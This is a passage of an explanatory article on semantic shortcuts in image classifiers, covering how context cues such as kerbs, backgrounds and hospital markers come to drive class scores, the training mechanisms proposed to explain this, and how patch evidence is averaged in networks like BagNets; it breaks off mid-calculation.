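# Semantic shortcuts in image classifiers: when the surroundings of an object predict its class

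## What a semantic shortcut is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "car" and "no car". Suppose it receives a photograph of a street with a kerb and a trash can but no car. It still outputs "car", because kerbs and trash cans often appeared next to cars in the pictures it learned from. In a similar real case, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) found in *Patch Shortcuts* that a network scored trash cans in one picture and a kerb in another as strong evidence for "car".

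Most current image classifiers are neural networks. The network computes a number for each class, called the class score (or logit), and outputs the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's internal weights over many example pictures until the label people gave each picture tends to score highest. A label applies to the whole picture. The label "car" means that the picture contains a car, but it doesn't indicate which pixels show the car and which show the kerb. A patch, which is a small rectangular piece of the picture (perhaps 17 by 17 pixels), can therefore come from a picture labelled "car" without containing any part of a car.

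A single label for a whole picture can leave out much of what the picture shows. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with one label per photograph. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses an ImageNet picture of a person posing with a freshly caught fish. The picture is labelled "tench", the species of the fish, and there is no class for the person. Another picture, from the class "computer mouse" and reproduced in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), also shows objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk. For *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators picked out the main object in 2,156 pictures with several objects. In 650 of these pictures, the majority chose something other than the labelled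 object. Whoever wrote the list of classes partly decided what counts as "the object" and what counts as its surroundings.

Given that decision, a picture divides into object evidence, such as the wheels or windscreen of a car, and context, which is everything else. Whether a network uses a particular piece of context is then a matter of measurement. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare the class score of a picture with the score of the same picture after the removal of one cue, leaving the rest as it was as far as possible:

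effect of the cue = class score with the cue − class score without it

If the difference is positive, the cue was evidence for the class for that network, whether or not a person would consider it evidence. The predicted class may still stay the same. For example, erasing the kerb may lower the score for "car" but leave it the highest-scoring class.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue accidentally linked to the class. It works on pictures like the training pictures and fails when that link breaks. In a semantic shortcut, the cue is something a person can see and name that is not part of the object. Rosenzweig and colleagues contrast semantic shortcuts with "brittle features", statistical artefacts in the pixels that people mostly cannot perceive, but add that the two notions overlap somewhat.

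### Objects, backgrounds and overlays

The trash can is a co-occurring object, a separate thing that tends to appear in the same pictures as the object being classified. ImageNet has many of these. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of fingers, which appear in pictures of the class "band aid" but are not part of a band aid.

A background is the setting itself, such as the kerb or the road surface. In the best-known example, grassland predicts "cow". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. It also describes the reverse error, in which a green hillside with no animals is labelled a "herd of grazing sheep". The line between background and co-occurring object is often hard to draw. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026), the evidence for "basketball" often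 coincided with the players, who are co-occurring objects, and the court, which is background.

An overlay is something added to the picture that was never part of the scene, such as the watermarks that *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) reports on 15–20% of the horse images in PASCAL VOC 2007, an older collection of labelled photographs. The metal tokens in chest X-rays are a borderline case. Radiology technicians place them on the patient before the exposure, and the practice differs slightly between hospitals. A network for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise the token and thereby identify the hospital, which helps predict pneumonia because its rate differs between hospitals.

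The link between these cues and the class can come from the world or from how the images were collected, and the source affects what anyone can do about it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) calls these correlations "world-induced" and "sampling-induced". Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds, so even a fair sample of bird photographs would link the bird to the water. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. Careful collectors can crop out a signature or a watermark, but they cannot remove the kerb in the same way, because cars park at kerbs and another hundred thousand street photographs would mostly repeat the pattern. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that simply enlarging a dataset does not remove shortcut opportunities.

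### Correlated, spurious and harmful cues

So far, "the network uses the kerb" has meant anything from a slight change in the score to an outright error. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) defines these degrees separately. Let C be the set of all pictures that contain an object of the class, and S the set of all pictures that contain the cue. In the street example, C holds every picture with a car in it and S every picture with a kerb.

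The cue is *correlated* with the class when some pictures contain both (C ∩ S is not empty) and some contain the cue without the object (S \ C is not empty). Taken literally, this is a weak condition, since almost any two things appear together in some photograph. The accompanying explanation is stricter, because it says that the cue occurs frequently with the object, though its presence does not imply that the object is there. Correlation in this sense is a property of the pictures and does not depend on any classifier.

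The cue becomes *spurious* when a classifier learns it as a feature of the class, so that its presence raises the class score. A network can learn kerbs as a feature of cars even if it also recognises cars well by their wheels and windscreens. Neuhaus and colleagues do not consider every such feature harmful, since people also use context to be surer of what they see.

A cue is *harmful* when it is enough to trigger the class without the object. This can be tested on S \ C, the images with kerbs but no cars. A kerb is spurious if it slightly raises the score for "car" on an empty street, and harmful if it raises that score above the score for "no car", causing a false positive.

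According to the paper, the definitions rest on simplifications. They assume that every picture has one certain class, which is often untrue, as the photograph of the computer mouse shows. "Alone" is also an idealisation, because every street photograph contains more than a kerb. Still, the definitions make a vague complaint about context specific enough for a researcher to check picture by picture.

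Semantic shortcuts cause harm in two ways. In a *class extension*, the classifier outputs the class on all of C ∪ S instead of only on C. For example, it labels a bird feeder with no bird at it a "hummingbird". A *shared feature* is a cue that appears in pictures of two classes, k and l. If more of the training pictures with the cue belong to class k, the network associates the cue with k and then outputs k for pictures of l that contain it. For example, it labels a fountain with a water jet a "fireboat" because jets were more common in the fireboat pictures.

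One cue can do both. The feeder also leads the classifier to the wrong answer when a bee is sitting on it, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

With only two classes, as in the car example, the forms coincide. Every street without a car belongs to "no car", so whenever kerbs extend the class "car", the classifier mislabels pictures from the other class. A test can reveal this error if it includes enough empty streets with kerbs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes but none for a feeder without a bird, so the usual test set has no pictures of that kind to misclassify. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that monitoring test performance cannot detect a class extension.

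### Why test accuracy does not reveal the problem

Developers normally judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of pictures held back from training that it labels correctly. They usually get these pictures by splitting one collection at random, so the test pictures are new to the network but come from the same streets, cameras and photographers, and the same objects tend to appear together in them. Suppose that 95% of the pictures with a kerb also contain a car, in both the training set and the test set. The rule "kerb means car" is then right on 95% of the kerb pictures in each set, and the test accuracy does not reveal that the rule relies on the kerb rather than the car.

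Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example of a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes moved to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules would have worked on the first test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). More testing on similar pictures could not show which rule the network had learned.

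This leads to their taxonomy of decision rules, a series of ever smaller sets. Only some of all possible rules fit the training pictures. Only some of those also fit new pictures from the same source, and the rest have overfitted. Fewer still keep working on pictures that differ systematically from the training set, which the field calls out-of-distribution data. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training pictures and on new pictures from the same source but fails on out-of-distribution data.

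A classifier can score well on a test and still rely heavily on shortcuts. UrbanCars is a benchmark of composited pictures in which the background behind a car and a second object beside it both usually match the car's class. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained in the ordinary way, reached 98.5% accuracy on test pictures with the same pattern. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points when the background conflicted with the class, by 10.1 points when the second object did, and by 61.4 points, to about 37%, when both did. Presumably either cue can compensate for the other if it still matches the class. Varying only the backgrounds would have revealed a mild weakness and missed most of the problem.

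Averages also conceal shortcuts because context is usually informative. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) discusses this for satellite images, where neighbouring objects tend to share a class. Inferring a building's condition from its surroundings improves accuracy on average but lowers it on exceptions, such as the one intact house in a ruined street. The paper also notes that accuracy is overestimated when test samples are geographically close to training samples. The car classifier in *Patch Shortcuts* was right on about 97% of its test images but still produced false positives on streets without cars.

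### The origin of the term, and how usage varies

The name "shortcut learning" became a common heading through the 2020 article by Geirhos and colleagues, who did not claim to have found a new phenomenon. Researchers had long studied pieces of it under names such as "dataset bias" and "covariate shift". The article's contribution was to argue that many odd failures, the cow on the beach and the pneumonia detector among them, were one failure: a rule that does well on the standard benchmark and does not carry over to harder conditions. It also drew a parallel with animal psychology, where the term is "unintended cue learning". Rats in a maze once seemed to distinguish colours that rat eyes should barely register, until the experimenters controlled for smell and found that the animals had been going by the odour of the paint. (The story reached the authors by personal communication, so it is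 better as an illustration than as evidence.)

Their definition depends on which solution somebody intended, and they concede that this is "in the eye of the beholder". Later authors have answered that question differently.

Singla and Feizi use the broadest sense. They call a feature "core" if it is always part of the object and "spurious" if it is likely to occur with the object without being part of it, whether or not it causes errors. They asked crowd workers whether the visual pattern that a network responded to was on the main object, on a separate object or in the background, and labeled the feature spurious if most workers placed it anywhere other than on the main object.

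Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, also count background, texture and secondary objects as non-essential, but they formally define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the class. Steinmann and colleagues object that this leaves out the most dangerous case. A watermark that appeared on every horse picture and no others would predict the class perfectly but still be spurious. In their terms, a spurious correlation exists in the data, relative to a task, and becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Which feature is spurious can therefore change with the task. For someone who wants to identify the habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the bird is the distraction.

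In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but only 12 of the 287 machine-learning papers that Bell and Wang sampled relied on a causal definition. The others called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is something a person would not use (53), with some papers giving several reasons. Bell and Wang also observe that work on images commonly assumes, without argument, that backgrounds are irrelevant. This assumption persists, and *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) notes that researchers often frame the effects of context on recognition as shortcut learning.

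For the car classifier, the disagreement is about kerbs with cars beside them. Suppose such a kerb raises the "car" score, but the classifier would have predicted "car" from the car alone. Singla and Feizi would call the kerb spurious, and Neuhaus and colleagues would agree but would not yet call it harmful. There is no dispute about a kerb that makes the classifier predict "car" in an empty street.

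## How training turns co-occurrence into evidence for a class

A network can learn the kerb as evidence for "car" because nothing in ordinary training distinguishes the kerb from the car beside it. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, or log-loss. For one picture, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If the label is "car", the loss is 0.693 when the network gives "car" a probability of 0.5, and 0.105 when it gives 0.9. The formula includes the label and the network's output but no positions in the picture, so the loss falls by the same amount whether the wheels or the kerb raised the probability.

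The training algorithm calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on more pictures. A feature that is active more often in "car" pictures than in the others therefore tends to get a larger weight for "car", whatever it depicts.

### An invented example with 1,000 street pictures

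The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a training set contains 500 pictures with a car and 500 without. Kerbs appear in 80% of the car pictures (400) and in 20% of the others (100). Of the 500 pictures with a kerb, 400 contain a car, so the probability of a car given a kerb, written P(car | kerb), is 0.8. The odds of a car are 1 to 1 before anyone looks at the picture and 4 to 1 once a kerb is visible:

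odds with a kerb = odds before × (0.80 / 0.20) = 1 × 4 = 4

A network adds evidence instead of multiplying it, so we use the logarithm of this factor of 4, which is about 1.39. With two classes, the "car" score minus the "no car" score equals the logarithm of the odds of a car. A network with no information except kerbs would therefore reach its lowest loss by scoring "car" 1.39 higher than "no car" when there is a kerb and 1.39 lower when there is none. Its average loss would be 0.500 per picture, compared with 0.693 for a network that always gives each class a probability of 50%.

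If 80% of the pictures without cars also showed a kerb, the factor would be 0.80/0.80 = 1 and its logarithm 0. The kerb would then provide no evidence for a car, even though it appears in 400 of the 500 car pictures. The strength of the evidence depends as much on the choice of pictures without cars as on the choice of pictures with them.

Suppose an earlier part of the network also provides a signal from the car itself, detecting 90% of the cars (450) with no false alarms. Logistic regression, a very simple classifier, multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. If both weights start at zero, every picture gets a probability of 0.5. The size of the gradient for each weight is the average, over all 1,000 pictures, of (label − probability) × signal, where the label is 1 for "car" and 0 for "no car".

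| Signal | Calculation | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Kerb, strength 1 | (400 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.5) / 1,000 | 0.15 |
| Car, strength 1 | (450 × 0.5 × 1) / 1,000 | 0.225 |
| Car, strength 0.5 | (450 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 1,000 | 0.1125 |

Both weights rise in the first step. The car signal's weight rises more at full strength, but the kerb's rises more if the car signal reaches the last layer at half strength. Halving the car signal does not make it less informative, because it still appears in the same pictures. A rule using only the car signal would be right on 950 of the 1,000 pictures, and a rule using only the kerb on 800. The car signal is more *predictive* at either strength, but at half strength it is less *available*, meaning the network cannot pick it up as easily.

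When the network learns the kerb faster at first, it also learns the car more slowly. Suppose training first fits the kerb as well as possible, so that the network gives a probability of 0.8 to pictures with a kerb and 0.2 to the rest. Most car pictures then have little error left. If the detector works equally well with and without kerbs, the gradient for the full-strength car signal falls from 0.225 to 0.144.

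That is still well above zero, so longer training would keep raising the weight of the car signal. Even an ideal classifier would still use the kerb, because the detector misses 50 cars and 40 of those have a kerb in the picture. But it would not answer "car" because of a kerb alone, since only 40 of the 140 pictures with a kerb and no car signal contain a car, a probability of about 0.29. The kerb would be spurious in the sense of Neuhaus and colleagues, but not harmful. Co-occurrence explains why the kerb gets some weight, but not why some networks give it more weight than the counts justify.

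### Simplicity bias

One explanation is that training tends to find simple rules, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. They had often cited it to explain why networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They give the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based on colour is simple and gets most pictures right but fails on polar bears, while a more complex rule based on shape could be almost perfect.

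Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. In one of their artificial datasets, each example was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which determined the class. A single threshold on the first number separated the two classes. Each of the other 49 required four thresholds, because the classes alternated across five bands of values.

After training, the researchers replaced some of the numbers in each example with values from other examples, which broke the link between those numbers and the label. When they scrambled the simple number this way, the networks did no better than chance. When they scrambled all 49 complex numbers, the networks still ranked the examples perfectly. The result was the same with 249 complex numbers. When the researchers removed the simple number before training, the networks learned the complex ones and reached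 100% accuracy.

Each picture in a second dataset combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. One class paired the digit zero with a car, and the other paired the digit one with a truck. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, classified these pictures perfectly from the digit, and scrambling the photographs did not affect their results. One of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

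The digit was the better cue in that test, so ignoring the photograph did not lower accuracy on pictures of the same kind. In a harder test, the simple cue allowed only 95% accuracy, while each of the complex cues allowed 100%. Small networks still relied on the simple cue alone and got about 95% of new examples right. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

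These experiments show that a network can ignore a sufficient cue completely, but applying that result to kerbs is conjecture. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features are simple, and their measure depends on data built from separate parts. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They set out to supply one for networks with a single hidden layer. It is not obvious how to count the pieces that a kerb or a windscreen in a street photograph requires, or which of them would need fewer.

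### Predictivity and availability

A cue can be hard to use because it is complex, faint or small. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) group such factors as "availability" and vary them separately from predictivity, the share of examples for which a cue alone gives the right label.

They compared each network with the best possible statistical classifier for the same data, since even that classifier makes some use of an imperfect cue:

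shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best classifier's reliance on it

To measure reliance, the researchers presented 900 combinations of the two cues and checked whether the decisions followed the shortcut or the more predictive "core" cue. The bias can range from −1 to 1.

In the first experiments, each of the 3,200 training examples was a list of 100 numbers containing a core cue and a shortcut cue. The core cue had a predictivity of 0.9, and the researchers set the shortcut's predictivity anywhere up to that value. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it. When both cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less predictive. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification produced a bias that grew as the researchers added layers to the network.

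Linear models showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce a clear bias. This limits what the logistic-regression step in the kerb example can explain, because a linear model can compensate for a half-strength signal by doubling the signal's weight.

Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference mathematically for very wide two-layer networks. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a × μ, where a is the cue's amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 corresponds to 1.04. With these values, the less predictive cue dominates once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. In a linear network, amplification does not affect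 the comparison. The derivation uses several approximations, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact threshold.

The size of an object in a picture affects its availability. Researchers trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network's bias towards the circle increased with the circle's area. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if the square was more predictive of the class.

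The researchers then used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird matching the label in 99% of the training pictures and varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background fell much more than it would for the ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird or removing parts of the background or its colour made the networks rely more on the bird. The same kinds of change also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, although the pretraining seemed to help.

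This is closer to the street scene than bands of numbers are. A kerb can run across the whole width of a picture in which a parked car fills one corner. But enlarging the bird also shrinks the visible background, so that test cannot separate the effect of a larger bird from the effect of less background.

### The account from gradients and cross-entropy

Neither account explains why training doesn't eventually correct the mistake. If the car alone determines the label, a network that relied only on the car could reduce the loss to almost zero. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that the loss itself steers training towards the shortcut.

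In one experiment, a linear model was trained on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number always equalled the label (+1 or −1). Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large and agreed with the label in 90% of the examples. The other 298 were random noise. In the test data, the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model classified all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, which is worse than guessing. Test accuracy stayed poor even after 50,000 passes through the training data, although the training loss fell to around one billionth.

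The explanation depends on the margin, which is the model's score multiplied by the correct label. A positive margin means a correct answer. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, so training can always lower it further by increasing them. For linear models on data that a straight boundary can separate, earlier mathematical work had shown that the model approaches the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

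The shortcut helps keep the weights small because its values are ten times as large as the perfect cue's, so it needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same margin. It gives the wrong answer for about 100 of the 1,000 training examples, but the model can memorise those exceptions from their random noise. Memorising noise does not help on new examples, and the model was right on only about 30% of the test examples where the shortcut was wrong. Puli and colleagues proved that the shortcut outweighs the perfect cue when the exceptions are few enough and both the shortcut's scale and the number of noise values are large enough. This can happen even when the model has no more weights than training examples.

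In the street example, the exceptions are pictures of cars without a kerb and kerbs without a car. A network with enough capacity could classify these training pictures correctly by memorising an unusual wall or shadow in each one, and still use the kerb to classify all the others.

If this account is right, a loss that stops rewarding ever larger margins should reduce the reliance on shortcuts. Puli and colleagues tried four such losses on photographs. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 70.8% with ordinary cross-entropy and between 75.9% and 80.5% with the new losses. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. These are averages over only two training runs. The gains are consistent with the account, but roughly a fifth of the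 worst group on each dataset remained misclassified, so margins are probably not the whole cause.

The three accounts overlap, and each covers cases that another does not. Simplicity bias cannot explain Puli and colleagues' result, because their shortcut and their perfect cue are equally simple. They also object that simplicity bias describes early training but does not explain why networks fail to learn the better cue later. Puli and colleagues' theorem does not apply to squared error, but Hermann and colleagues found a bias in networks trained with that loss, so cross-entropy cannot be the only source.

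The studies of linear models used different data, which may explain why their findings appear to conflict. Hermann and colleagues' examples had no separate noise values that a model could use to memorise exceptions, and their core cue was right only 90% of the time. The assumption that the car "suffices" is therefore important, and it holds if the network can detect every car. If some cars are too distant or too well hidden, the kerb provides real information, and the question becomes how much the network overuses it.

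These experiments date from 2020 to 2023. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) still describe simplicity bias as a central weakness of neural networks. They add that a network can easily overfit the few training pictures that contradict a shortcut, so those pictures do not prevent it from learning the shortcut. This matches the mechanism Puli and colleagues proposed, but Delzer and Bender compare methods of correction, not the competing explanations.

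### Cues from data collection: chest X-rays

The theories apply in the same way to cues from the world, such as a kerb, and cues from how people collected the pictures, but the two kinds of cue make classifiers fail in different places. Chest X-rays provide the clearest evidence on collection cues because researchers can test a network at a hospital that contributed no training data.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

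The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is chance). A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Within each hospital, where that ranking is no better than chance, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

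The drop to 0.815 could have several causes, since hospitals differ in their patients and in how they label pictures, and only 39 of the Indiana pictures showed pneumonia. To isolate one cause, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

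| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The middle row, where the hospitals have equal rates, corresponds to kerbs that are equally common with and without cars. The hospital then gives no evidence about the class, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The more the rates differed, the better the network did at the training hospitals, but it did no better in Indiana. The estimates for Indiana are uncertain enough to overlap, so the rise at the training hospitals is better established than the decline in Indiana.

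The X-rays contained signs of the hospital besides the metal tokens. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital and divided each X-ray into 49 regions. On average, about 36 of the regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Much of this evidence probably came from differences in equipment or image processing that a person could not name, so it falls outside the definition of a semantic shortcut.

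During the COVID-19 pandemic, some developers built training sets in which the positive and negative images came from entirely separate sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated such a set in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combining 408 COVID-positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any sign of an X-ray's source therefore perfectly predicted its label. The networks trained on this set did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

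DeGrave and colleagues then edited the X-rays to find out which cues mattered. They swapped the markers that show the left or right side of the body between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the swaps had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from an ImageNet network, lost just as much performance at other hospitals. This is unsurprising, because a shortcut that predicts every label is useful even to a model with no bias towards available cues.

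More careful collection can remove some of these cues but may leave others. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that differences in sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither problem. But when DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain, those networks also did much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models.

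### Cues from the world

Testing at another hospital can reveal a collection cue because the accidental link usually doesn't hold there. Cues from the world are harder to detect this way. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays of the condition therefore show the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. A network that learned to detect tubes could do well at every hospital that treats patients the same way, but in an emergency department it could miss new patients who don't have a tube yet.

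DeGrave and colleagues warn of a similar problem with the patient's sex, which networks can recognise in X-rays from any hospital. If the disease is more common in one sex everywhere, a network can use sex to predict it and still pass a test on data from other hospitals.

Kerbs, like chest tubes and the feeders in ImageNet's hummingbird pictures, also occur with the class they predict outside the training data. A car classifier that relies on kerbs may therefore stay accurate in a city that was not in its training data, but still label pictures of empty streets there as "car".

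## How local patches add up to a class score

A kerb fills only a small part of a street photograph, so it can lead a classifier to answer "car" only if evidence from that part contributes to the score for the whole image. Most modern image classifiers combine evidence from different parts of the image by averaging it.

### The class score as a mean

A convolutional network such as a ResNet-50 processes a picture in layers. Each layer combines values from small neighbourhoods of the previous layer, and the grid of values becomes coarser in later layers. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grid of a ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 = 49 cells. Each cell holds 2,048 numbers, called its feature vector, which describe what the network has detected around that position.

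Global average pooling turns the 49 vectors into a single average vector. A linear layer then multiplies this average by a set of weights for each class and adds a constant for each class. Write N for the number of cells, h_i for the feature vector of cell i, Θ for the weights, b for the constants and z for the class scores:

z = Θᵀ((1/N) Σ h_i) + b

Both steps are linear, so the network could score each cell first and average afterwards, with the same result:

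z = (1/N) Σ (Θᵀh_i + b)

The expression in brackets is the patch score of cell i. The class score of a picture is therefore the mean of its patch scores. For example, suppose two cells have one feature each, with values 1 and 5, and the class has a weight of 2 and a constant of −1. Averaging the features first gives 3, and the class score is then 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. Scoring each cell first gives 1 and 9, and their mean is also 5.

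This makes patch scores easy to obtain from a trained network. Rosenzweig and colleagues found the kerb and the trash cans by swapping the last two layers in this way. The identity holds only if the last layer is linear. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, published in June 2026, Aray Karjauv trained a ResNet-18 with three layers after the pooling step instead of one. Its accuracy hardly changed (71.4% instead of 70.5%), but the share of object cells that gave the correct class on their own fell from 52.8% to 16.3%.

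Every patch score has the same weight in this mean, 1/N, so pooling, like the loss, does not favour a windscreen over a kerb during training. A network can still learn which cells matter if the surroundings vary enough. Karjauv showed this with 500,000 artificial pictures, each containing three to five geometric figures and a label for only one of them, chosen at random. A ResNet-18 matched the label in about 26% of test pictures, as expected from guessing among the visible figures. Yet 94% of the cells on a figure gave the correct class for a figure at that location. Unlike kerbs and cars, the figures appeared together at random, so none of them predicted another's label.

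### BagNets

In an ordinary network, a patch's score also depends on parts of the picture outside that patch. The part of the picture that can affect a cell is called its receptive field. In a deep network, the receptive fields of the cells in the last grid overlap heavily, and each can cover most of the picture.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that score small patches of a picture separately. They started from a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3 × 3 convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions, with 1 × 1 convolutions, which do not. The resulting BagNets have receptive fields of 9, 17 or 33 pixels on each side. A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch, converts them into one score per class and averages each class's scores over all the patches.

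BagNets are named after "bag of words", a way of classifying documents by counting their words and ignoring their order. A BagNet likewise ignores where patches are in the image. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

BagNets did surprisingly well for 2019. With 17-pixel patches, the correct label was among the five highest-scoring classes for 80.5% of ImageNet pictures, about as often as for AlexNet, a well-known early deep network. With 33-pixel patches, this rose to 87.6%. The best bag-of-features models from before deep learning had reached about 75%. The single highest-scoring class was correct for 41.4%, 55.1% and 61.3% of pictures in the three BagNets, from the smallest patches to the largest. The classifiers in Karjauv's study reached 78.4% to 84.7% on this measure.

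A network can therefore recognise many ImageNet classes without using the arrangement of a picture's parts. Some of the useful patches show context. BagNets often identified a tench by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. But in ten randomly chosen pictures, most of the local evidence lay on the objects, and the BagNets made little use of backgrounds such as the forest behind a deer.

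Brendel and Bethge also replaced each patch score with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a suitable threshold, top-five accuracy stayed within 3–4% of the original. The number of patches that support a class therefore seems to matter more than the exact score of each patch.

It is less clear whether ordinary networks work the same way. Brendel and Bethge masked several parts of a picture, first one at a time and then together. In VGG-16, an older network, the separate effects of masking parts more than 30 pixels apart nearly added up to the effect of masking them together, as they would in a BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts.

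Later experiments also found differences between networks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut pictures into squares and shuffled them. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy on a 3 × 3 grid but only 28% on a 6 × 6 grid, where each square was about 37 pixels wide. On the finer grid, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, and people kept 76%. The squares in the finer grid were larger than any BagNet patch, so the ResNet-50 with basic training was not simply adding up evidence from small patches, although the artificial edges between the squares may explain some of its loss.

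*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that only a model sensitive to arrangement can pass. The test uses generated sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one order and another in a different order, such as a wolf and an elephant. BagNets recognised both objects in 1.4% to 5.5% of the pairs, which is close to chance, and a ResNet-50 did so in 16.7%. SigLIP, a newer model trained on pictures with text, recognised both in 77.8%. The BagNet results show that classifying ImageNet images requires little information about arrangement, but some current models can use much more of it.

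### How much one patch can change

Suppose a car classifier divides each picture into 11 × 18 = 198 patches, as the BagNet of Rosenzweig and colleagues did. Each patch's score is its score for "car" minus its score for "no car", and the classifier labels the picture "car" when the mean of the patch scores is above zero. The scores in this example are invented.

A picture of an empty street has a mean score of −0.05. Someone then puts a trash can in one patch, and that patch's score rises from −0.5 to 10:

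change in the mean = (10 − (−0.5)) / 198 = 10.5 / 198 ≈ 0.053

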